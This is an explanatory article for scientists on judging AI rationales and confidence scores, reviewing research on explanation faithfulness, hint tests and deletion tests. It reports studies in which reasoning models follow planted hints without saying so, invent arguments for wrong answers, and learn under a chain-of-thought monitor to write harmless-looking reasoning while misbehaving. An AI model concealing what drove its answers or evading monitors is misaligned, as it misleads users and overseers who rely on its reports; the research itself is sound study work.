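# AI explanations for scientists: what a plain-language rationale and a confidence score can and cannot show

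## What a scientist receives from an AI system, and the terms needed to judge it

AI systems now suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, molecules to synthesise and experiments to run. Many of these suggestions come with a reason in ordinary language, and some with a score for how confident the system is. The study of such reasons is called explainable AI or interpretability, and much of its vocabulary is older than the chatbots that now write the reasons.

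One example is Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that makes and measures materials on its own. AI algorithms choose each new experiment based on earlier results. In December 2025 a team led by Jie Xu, of Argonne and the University of Chicago, described an "AI advisor" for Polybot in *Nature Chemical Engineering*. The advisor is another algorithm, which monitors the ones choosing the experiments. The team tested it on mixed ion-electron conducting polymers, soft organic materials that carry both ions and electrons and might suit wearable electronics. Polybot spread the polymer on a substrate, built transistors from it and measured how well they moved and stored charge. Between rounds, its algorithms varied the solution's concentration, the temperature and speed of deposition, and the substrate's features.

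Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* describes an AI advisor that tracked the progress of experiments, analysed the data and compared the performance of the algorithms. It sent the patterns it found to the scientists over a livestream. When the gains began to shrink, the advisor recommended switching to a different algorithm. The scientists did so, and the devices improved significantly. The advisor also identified deposition speed as the largest contributor to better performance, so the scientists widened the range of speeds they were testing and got further gains. The study took 64 experiments, out of more than 4,300 possible combinations of conditions.

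The people made the decisions throughout. In *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, Henry Chan, one of the lead scientists, told Dailing that the interaction was "mostly one-way", with the advisor providing information that the humans may or may not act on. The advisor does not yet learn from what they do.

The message about deposition speed summarised the experiments so far and gave no physical reason, but its advice worked. To find a reason, the team examined ten representative samples with lasers, X-rays and electric current, and found that wider spaces between layers and thinner fibres went with better performance.

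This account comes from the institutions that built the system, and people in the drug industry report more modest results. The Pistoia Alliance is a non-profit that promotes collaboration in life-sciences research. Its *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026) reports a poll from its spring conference, in which 54% said that teams working on regulatory submissions and reporting benefit most from AI, and 21% said the same of research analysis teams. Another 13% saw value in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab. Christian Baber, the Alliance's chief portfolio officer, told Buntz (2026), in *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, that only 9% saw impact in decision support, which is the use that a rationale and a confidence score are meant to serve.

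The poll has limits. The Alliance published the attendance, 300, but not how many people answered. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, sponsored the poll. If all the percentages come from one question about where the benefits are greatest, a respondent who chose regulatory work may still find AI useful for decisions. And 69% said their organisations lack clear metrics for AI's effect on the cost or time of drug research, so most of the answers are probably impressions. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI's value*, also cites an April 2025 survey by the market-research firm IDC, in which 73% of industry participants reported "spectacular" or "significant" improvements in core operations from software with AI built in. IDC asked a different question, and its survey is older. The Pistoia figures are weak evidence about how good the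 decision support is, but decent evidence that the industry finds AI most useful for work with text, which is also how Baber explained them to Buntz in *Why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's impact* (2026).

### The three parts of a suggestion

Suppose a system recommends depositing the next polymer film faster, writes that slow deposition leaves the fibres too thick, and reports 80% confidence. The prediction is that the faster film will conduct better, which an experiment can check. The rationale is the sentence about fibres. A scientist can ask whether slow deposition really does thicken fibres, and also whether fibre thickness influenced the system's recommendation. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If the system is well calibrated, about 80% of the suggestions it makes with 80% confidence will turn out right, which no single experiment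 can establish.

The answers to these questions can differ. The film deposited faster may conduct better because its layers sit further apart, in which case the prediction is correct but the rationale is wrong about the material. Or slow deposition may thicken the fibres, but the system based its recommendation on a crude trend in the earlier results. In that case, the sentence about fibres is true of the material but doesn't describe how the system reached its recommendation.

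### How a language model produces a reason

The software that writes the rationale is usually a language model, a kind of neural network. It has layers of simple units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples.

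The model writes by converting the text so far into numbers and passing them through its layers, which produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The numbers computed inside the layers are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, the activations depend on the input. They are therefore the nearest thing to a record of how the model reached a particular answer, but the reader of a rationale never sees them.

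A model writes a rationale by this procedure, as it does any other text, and nothing in the procedure makes it examine its own activations first. Later stages of training do not obviously help. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the outputs that people prefer, but those people see only the words. If they prefer the more convincing of two explanations, training pushes the model towards convincing explanations, which may or may not be accurate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is for tasks such as mathematics and code, where developers can check the result, but a correct result can come with a wrong explanation.

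Many current systems also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle and answers adapted from real model responses. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, saying that a sugar cube looks dark in coffee, is kept on a high shelf and drowns in the cup. A reasoning model first went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answered "coffee bean".

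Because a model writes in order, the defence of the sugar cube came too late to influence the answer. It is a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after, or separately from, the computation that gave the output. In the second response, the reasoning came first and was part of the model's input when it wrote "coffee bean". A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer, unlike a later justification. Experiments are needed to tell whether it did in a given case, since a model can also write out steps and then base its answer on something else.

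### One model narrating another

Some suggestions come from systems that are not language models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, outputs coordinates and confidence scores but no prose, so a laboratory may have a language model write the accompanying explanation. The prediction and the explanation then come from separate computations, and the language model has only the information about the prediction that the surrounding software passes to it. If it receives only the input and the result, it can still write a fluent explanation by drawing on what it has learned about proteins in general.

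Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, discussed an early version of this arrangement. One model learned to choose actions in a task, and a second learned to turn the first one's internal state into verbal explanations of strategy. The second model was trained to produce explanations that resembled those human players had given. Lipton wrote that such explanations may fail to describe the first model's decisions "however plausible they appear".

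Some commercial laboratory software splits the work between a language model and ordinary code. Buntz describes an assistant from Sapio Sciences in which the language model writes a database query, ordinary software runs it, and the scientist receives the query along with the results. The query is a record that the scientist can rerun. At Potato, another company, the language model proposes ideas and interprets the literature, while deterministic code calculates volumes and liquid transfers. In Google's Co-Scientist, by contrast, language-model agents generate, debate and rank the hypotheses themselves.

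A self-explanation is a reason given by the same language model that gave the answer. This makes it a better starting point than narration, but it doesn't guarantee that the reason describes how the model reached the answer. Lipton compares this with people, who, for all anyone knows, may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

### Explainability and interpretability

Researchers often used the word "interpretability" but seldom defined it, so Lipton divided it into two categories. The first is transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?" The second is post-hoc explanation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?"

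Lipton describes three kinds of transparency, each of which a model can have to a greater or lesser degree. A person may be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Each input and parameter may have an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for patients with high blood pressure. Mathematicians may also understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others, and a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

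Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar division in different terms. A black box is a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation, in the common usage Rudin describes, is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because its designers constrained its form so that people can understand it directly. Rudin argues for using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Scientists in particular should keep in mind Rudin's remark that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

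Lipton's and Rudin's papers are the usual sources for the distinction between explainability and interpretability, but Lipton counts post-hoc explanation as a form of interpretability and Rudin does not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review for pathologists, credits Lipton with the distinction, although Lipton used "interpretability" to cover both ideas. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, uses "interpretation" to mean relating a model's output to the system's purpose and its users' goals and values, which a person could do without knowing anything about the model's internals.

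Practitioners don't use the terms consistently either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in explaining software that processes text. Seven considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, and the researchers approached 94 people to recruit 14 of them (the last came by referral). But Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds similar inconsistency in the literature, where some authors still distinguish the terms and others treat them as synonyms.

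The most useful convention follows the majority in those interviews. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its output, either because the model is simple or because researchers have analysed its internals. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the set of methods that supply explanations of outputs, mostly for models that nobody understands directly, such as today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on these models' internal mechanisms and still describes a gap between what the models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. A model's rationale therefore gives a scientist an explanation, but does not by itself make the model any more interpretable.

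### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for judging an explanation come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, whose output is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Two months later, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they added that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's answer is correct.

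Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge acts on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would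 soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model had relied on.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful only indirectly, and each test rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. This looks doubtful, because Rudin points out that a second model can match a black box almost perfectly while using completely different features. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar answers, so an explanation should not change much after a trivial edit. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. Under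 this assumption, a researcher can check an explanation by deleting the words it marks as important and seeing whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this last assumption, and a model that responds to combinations of words would violate it.

Such tests can refute faithfulness more easily than they can prove it, because one counterexample is enough to refute it, while a proof might require testing every possible input. Any explanation shorter than the model's full computation also leaves something out, so none would meet a strict standard. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that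 the available tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness and that their results vary across tasks and models. Because of these differences, a claim that a rationale is faithful means little unless it specifies which test the rationale passed.

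## Whether a rationale mentions what influenced the answer

A self-explanation can leave out whatever decided the answer. One reason is that a rationale presents one step after another, while the model computes the answer along many paths at once. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the problem 24 ÷ 3. A model may recall the result as a fact, recognise it from the eight times table and calculate it, all in parallel, and then write out a long division. The written steps can even contradict the answer. In another of the paper's examples, a model gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change.

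Training does little to correct this. Developers can reward an accurate account of what influenced an answer only if they know what the influences were, and for an ordinary question nobody does. Even when the influences are known, rewarding only the answer does not produce an honest account. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted hints pointing to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Often the chain of thought contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.

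Rewarding the reasoning text directly can make it misleading. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which models were trained with a chain-of-thought monitor as part of the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, offers a more ordinary explanation for the omissions. A chain of thought helps a model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint seldom helps with that, so training for correct answers does not encourage it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Anthropic's result.

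### The hint test

Nobody has a record of what influenced an ordinary answer, so researchers add a known influence to the question and check whether the rationale mentions it. Suppose a chemist asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions, each about which of four solvents will dissolve a certain polymer. She then asks all 100 again, adding a line to each that says a senior colleague favours one of the solvents, always one the model did not pick the first time. The model switches to the colleague's solvent in 30 of the 100 cases. She reads those 30 rationales and finds that 9 give the colleague's opinion as a reason, so the acknowledgement rate is 9 out of 30, or 30%. The other 21 rationales argue for the new solvent on chemical grounds alone.

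The 30% applies only to answers that the hint changed. It does not mean that 70% of the model's rationales are false, or even that the chemistry in those 21 is wrong. With only 30 switches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. Some switches may also be unrelated to the hint, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If asking again without the hint moves 3 answers in 100 to the colleague's solvent, only about 27 of the switches are due to the hint, and the rate is nearer 33%.

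Researchers vary the details of these tests. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, and only questions that the model gets right without help, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be the model's own error. Its questions are open-ended because a model choosing among four options would sometimes guess the hinted one by chance. Another language model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the hint. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, open-source reasoning models almost always begin by summarising the question and regularly repeat the hint as they do so. This repetition doesn't show whether the hint affected the answer.

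Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples before each question and rearranged the options so that the correct answer in every example was A, according to Cornish and Rogers in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). In another experiment, they suggested an answer to the models. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and Barez and colleagues report that the explanations never mentioned the rearrangement. Both models are long obsolete, and neither had the training in extended reasoning that is now common.

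### Results on reasoning models

Anthropic tested two models that do have such training, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight DeepSeek R1. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, or invented metadata containing that answer. In others, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use what it found. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included those about unauthorised access, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%.

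The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Mentions were also rarer on harder questions, which is a bad sign for research use. But Anthropic points out that the model did not have to reason in writing to answer even these questions, and that the real influences might appear in the text if a task were hard enough to require written reasoning.

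Reasoning models seem to mention what influenced their answers more often than their predecessors did. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer. Barez and colleagues report a figure of 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model without the reasoning training. Chua and Evans suspect that the cause is rule-based rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Anthropic's results suggest that such rewards have a limited effect. When its researchers trained Claude further on hard mathematics and coding problems, the rate of mentions rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

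*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Six kinds of hint produced 10,276 switches in which a judge could assess the text. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

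R1 appears in four of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Questions | Hints | Switches in which R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General and science exams | Several kinds, some of them illicit | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | General exam | Cues such as a professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young | General and science exams | Similar to Anthropic's, but more explicit | 74.8% |
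| Cornish and Rogers | Logic puzzles | A developer's note giving the answer | 30 of 31 |

Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement. The standard matters a great deal. Young judged the same transcripts with a single language model (Claude Sonnet 4) and with a keyword search backed by a panel of three models. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% with the first method and 82.6% with the second. For hints in the form of an expert's opinion, it was 53.9% and 97.3%. Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh with one and first with the other. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the combination of model, hint, question and judge, so a laboratory can't look it up as a property of a model before choosing one.

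Two other headline figures have a different denominator, which makes them easy to misread. Cornish and Rogers gave R1 445 puzzles about the order of objects in a row, such as birds on a branch. In the strongest version of the test, a line labelled as a developer's note gave the answer as A. R1 mentioned the note in 94.6% of cases where A was wrong (283 of 299) and 1.4% of cases where A was right (2 of 146). These are shares of all answers in each group, including those the note did not change. Most answers did not change, since R1 had solved all but one of the puzzles without the note. A note that agrees with the model's own answer cannot cause a switch, so the usual hint test would have left out all 146 cases where A was right.

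R1 may have left the helpful notes out of its text because it ignored them. Cornish and Rogers reply that ignoring a hint is itself a choice that a faithful account would include, but that is a very demanding standard. Their better evidence is that the notes changed how R1 worked. Without a hint, its text showed some rechecking in about 62% of the puzzles whose answer was A. This fell to 45% with the helpful note and rose to nearly 100% with the harmful one. Cornish and Rogers measured rechecking by phrases such as "double-check" and by the alternatives that the model wrote out, so they can't tell whether the underlying computation changed too. But readers of the helpful cases would have seen fewer checks overall, and in 144 of the 146 cases the text gave no sign of why.

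Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This percentage, too, is of all trials, including those in which the model answered correctly and did not mention the hint. In one of Mehta's examples, Claude explains that GDP stands for gross domestic product without mentioning a false tag beside another option, which seems reasonable. In the main experiment, the models followed the hint 1,281 times and mentioned it in 899 of those cases, or 70%. That figure overstates how often models mention a hint they have followed under ordinary instructions, because it includes trials in which Mehta had told them to look for hints.

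Mehta also draws a stronger conclusion, that the models notice the hints and choose not to report them. When asked afterward whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta concedes that this is a leading question. When told to check for hints in questions that contained none, models still reported some in 68.2% of trials. That figure is itself unreliable, because the software that detected reports searched for words such as "hint", which also occur in statements that there are no hints. The study's counts are also inconsistent. The follow-up results imply about 33 denials in the main experiment, but the table of outcomes lists 317 cases in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and then denied noticing it. The study is decent evidence that models often don't mention hints, but poor evidence that the omission is deliberate.

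Most of these tests examine the chain of thought, which a scientist may never see. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, and a short final answer has less room to mention a hint. Still, the rationale that accompanies a suggestion is usually the final text, so the published acknowledgement rates probably overstate how often it mentions what influenced the answer.

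### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues conclude from findings like these that a chain of thought is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, because people can study a model by other means and a chain of thought can misstate how the model reached its answer. They were responding to a common practice, estimating that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of making a model interpretable. Among the medical papers, the share was 38%.

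They set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. First, its steps must be sound by the standards of the field. Second, the answer must depend on those steps, so a step does not count if the model could reverse it without changing its answer. Third, the steps must include everything relevant that caused the answer. This does not require a sentence for every internal operation, but a rationale fails the third condition if it omits a hint that made the model switch its answer.

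Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to that third condition. They argue that any short text about a vast parallel computation has to leave things out, so a missing hint may show only that the rationale is incomplete. A rationale could accurately describe how the model weighed the options and still omit the hint that prompted the weighing. They add that a rationale can pass the test by mentioning a hint that did not drive the decision.

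To support this, they ran the hint test on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test flagged at least 80% of the switches as unfaithful. They then replaced the whole chain of thought in the flagged cases with three dots. If the answer changed, it had depended on the text. This happened in more than 20% of the flagged cases in many settings, and in 60% in the most favourable one. They also adjusted the model's weights so that it "unlearned" a single reasoning step. For one of the models, at least half of the flagged cases that they could test in this way contained at least one step whose unlearning changed the answer.

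They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. The calculation compares two changes:

- direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = *p*(original question, reasoning written under the hint) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

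Suppose the model in the solvent example gives the colleague's solvent a probability of 10% without the colleague's remark. The chemist then pastes in the reasoning that the model wrote after reading the remark, without the remark itself, and the probability rises to 30%. The remark has raised the probability by 20 percentage points through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the colleague. Zaman and Srivastava found such indirect effects in all three small models when the hint came from a professor, and in several settings with larger models.

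This is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. It is less reassuring for a reader, because reasoning that presents the colleague's influence as an argument about polarity still hides where the answer came from. Barez and colleagues had already noted that a chain of thought can cause an answer without being faithful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "faithful" should include completeness, which no experiment will settle.

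The remaining argument concerns repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer every hinted question 128 times and kept the *n* runs that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes at least one mention is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 10 runs and 3 mentions, the score is 30% for one run and 83% for four. For the professor's hint, one model reached almost 90% at 16 runs, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata, or in a pattern of black squares marking the answer, the curves for the small models hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava infer that the model's reasoning about the professor was there all along and that a single run often fails to put it into words.

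The inference is weak, because the score can't fall as *k* grows and will rise if there are any mentions. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its runs would also reach about 89% at 16 runs. One that mentioned metadata in 0.2% of runs would reach 3%, which looks flat on a graph. Zaman and Srivastava reject this alternative because they argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but different starting rates are enough to produce the curves they found. The experiment also doesn't support their suggestion that tight limits on length cause much of the problem. They varied the number of attempts, not the length of each, and in Anthropic's study the longer texts were the ones that left out the hint.

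The measurements also depend on a language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint. According to human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no words from the hint and got the same results, so those two findings probably hold.

Barez and colleagues make the stronger case on sufficiency, since a single unacknowledged switch in the answer shows that a sensible rationale can omit the decisive influence. They have not shown how often this happens in ordinary work, where nobody plants hints. Zaman and Srivastava show that the rest of a rationale can still be relevant when it leaves out an influence. A reader cannot tell from either paper which sentences of a given rationale to believe. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that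 hint tests grade whole responses, not individual steps.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* takes a third position. It proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps the model with tasks requiring memory or planning, and it regards consistent faithfulness as a very high standard that most safety analyses may not need. This is reasonable for someone who monitors the scratchpad, but less helpful to a scientist who receives only a paragraph written after the work was done.

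### Omissions that matter to a scientist

Many omissions are harmless. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training and then explain it from the textbook. On this view, the doctor can still check the explanation, even though it is unfaithful. Likewise, in the solvent example, if the argument from polarity is sound and the polymer dissolves, it matters little to the chemist that the model started from a colleague's opinion.

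An unmentioned influence matters when the chemist counts the model's answer as a second opinion. Suppose she writes that she suspects the fibres are too thick and asks what is wrong with her film. The model agrees and gives a page of good reasons. If her remark produced the agreement, she has learned nothing new about the film, even though a second opinion now seems to support her hypothesis. Models often fail to mention this kind of influence. In Young's tests, they acknowledged an expert's opinion in 53.9% of the cases where they switched answers, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. Mehta compared seven kinds of hint and found that models most often followed the stated belief of a user who is usually correct, doing so in 45.5% of trials.

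A rationale may also omit the influence of a leaked answer. A spreadsheet of old compounds may have a column or file name that reveals which ones worked. A model that uses it will look accurate on those compounds but be useless on new ones, and its rationale may mention only molecular structure. In Young's study, about three in ten answer switches caused by an answer in the metadata went unacknowledged.

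Telling the model to declare its influences is a poor remedy. When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions differed between the groups, which may explain some of the change. It is safer to leave the opinion out and ask again in a new conversation, which applies the hint test to a single question. If the answer repeatedly changes when the opinion is removed, the opinion was probably responsible. If the answer stays the same, the opinion may still have had an effect. With the developer's notes, for example, R1 kept its correct answers but checked fewer of them.

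## Whether the reasons given predict the model's behaviour

Researchers use hint tests to find influences that a rationale leaves out. They can also check the influences it names by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. In a deletion test, they remove something the rationale cites from the input and ask the question again. In a prediction test, they show the rationale to an observer and see whether it helps the observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Both tests need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on commercial systems whose weights are secret.

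### Deleting what the rationale cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Google's medical model MedGemma and a small relative of DeepSeek R1, had to give their reasoning, an answer and a list of the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then deleted the cited concepts from the question, one at a time, and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is a simple fraction:

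score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what doctors would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts: the facial malformations, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the facial malformations or the mother's substance use, and changed when they deleted any of the other three. The score is therefore 3 out of 5, or 0.60.

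Most scores were much lower. Across all six models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, a pattern Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They suspect that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language.

### Redundant evidence and unstable answers

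A model may have used a concept even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model predicts that a polymer film will conduct well, and its rationale lists the film's wide layer spacing and thin fibres. Suppose also that either finding alone is enough to produce this prediction. If a chemist deletes one finding at a time, the prediction stays the same both times because the other finding still supports it. The rationale then scores 0 out of 2 even though the model used both findings, which she could discover only by deleting them together.

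Exam questions usually contain such redundancy because their writers supply several findings that point to the same diagnosis. If the cleft palate is deleted, the newborn's heart defect still suggests DiGeorge syndrome, and a good doctor might not change the answer either. Redundancy could also explain why scores were lowest on easy questions. The model MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones. A model may also have memorized a published exam question during training, in which case deleting a phrase makes little difference. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave deleting several concepts at once to future work.

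The opposite error is also possible. If a model is unsure of its answer, almost any edit may change it, including one that removes nothing important. One control would be to delete text the rationale did not cite and count how often the answer changes. Bolla and colleagues report no such control, but another of their experiments is a rough substitute. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways while keeping all the clinical details, and recorded how often the answers changed.

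| Model | Answer changed after deletion of a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

On average, rewording changed about 22% of the answers, almost as many as deletion did. For three of the models, deletion had no more effect than rewording. For DeepSeek and MedGemma, deletion had more than twice the effect of rewording, so some of the concepts they cited probably did matter. The comparison is imperfect, because rewording alters the whole question and deletion removes only a phrase. But even when the researchers repeated a question word for word, between 4% and 27% of a model's runs differed from its usual answer.

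The newborn case has the same weakness, because one of the three rewordings also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer. The question as printed in the paper doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome or the parathyroid glands, apart from the low hormone level among the answer options, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted to test those two concepts. If they deleted nothing, the changes in the answer were noise, and the score should be 1 out of 5.

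Instability would also produce the correctness paradox, because an unsure model is more likely to be wrong and changes its answer more readily. The study's figures fit this explanation. The less consistent a model's answers were over ten repeats of a question, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.47). MedGemma's average score was 0.90 on the questions where fewer than 70% of its runs agreed. A high score can therefore be a sign of guessing, and the gap between 0.212 and 0.398 is poor evidence that models reason worse when they are right.

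Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with one another. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 1/9, or 11%. The researchers conclude that models that agree do not necessarily share a line of reasoning. However, when a single model answered the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. The models differed from one another about as much as each differed from itself, perhaps because they had many relevant findings to choose from or worded the same finding in different ways.

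In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful version of the deletion test. They tested every concept in a question, whether or not the rationale cited it, so they could also find concepts that affected the answer but were missing from the rationale. They asked each version of a question 50 times and measured how far the distribution of answers moved, so one stray answer made little difference. Their score is the correlation between how much each concept affects the answers and how often the rationales cite it. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

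On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models are now old, and 30 questions are too few for a precise estimate. Claude's score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. Some rationales do score well with this method. All three models scored 0.95 on five questions with a plain factual answer, such as which of two drivers stayed in the car.

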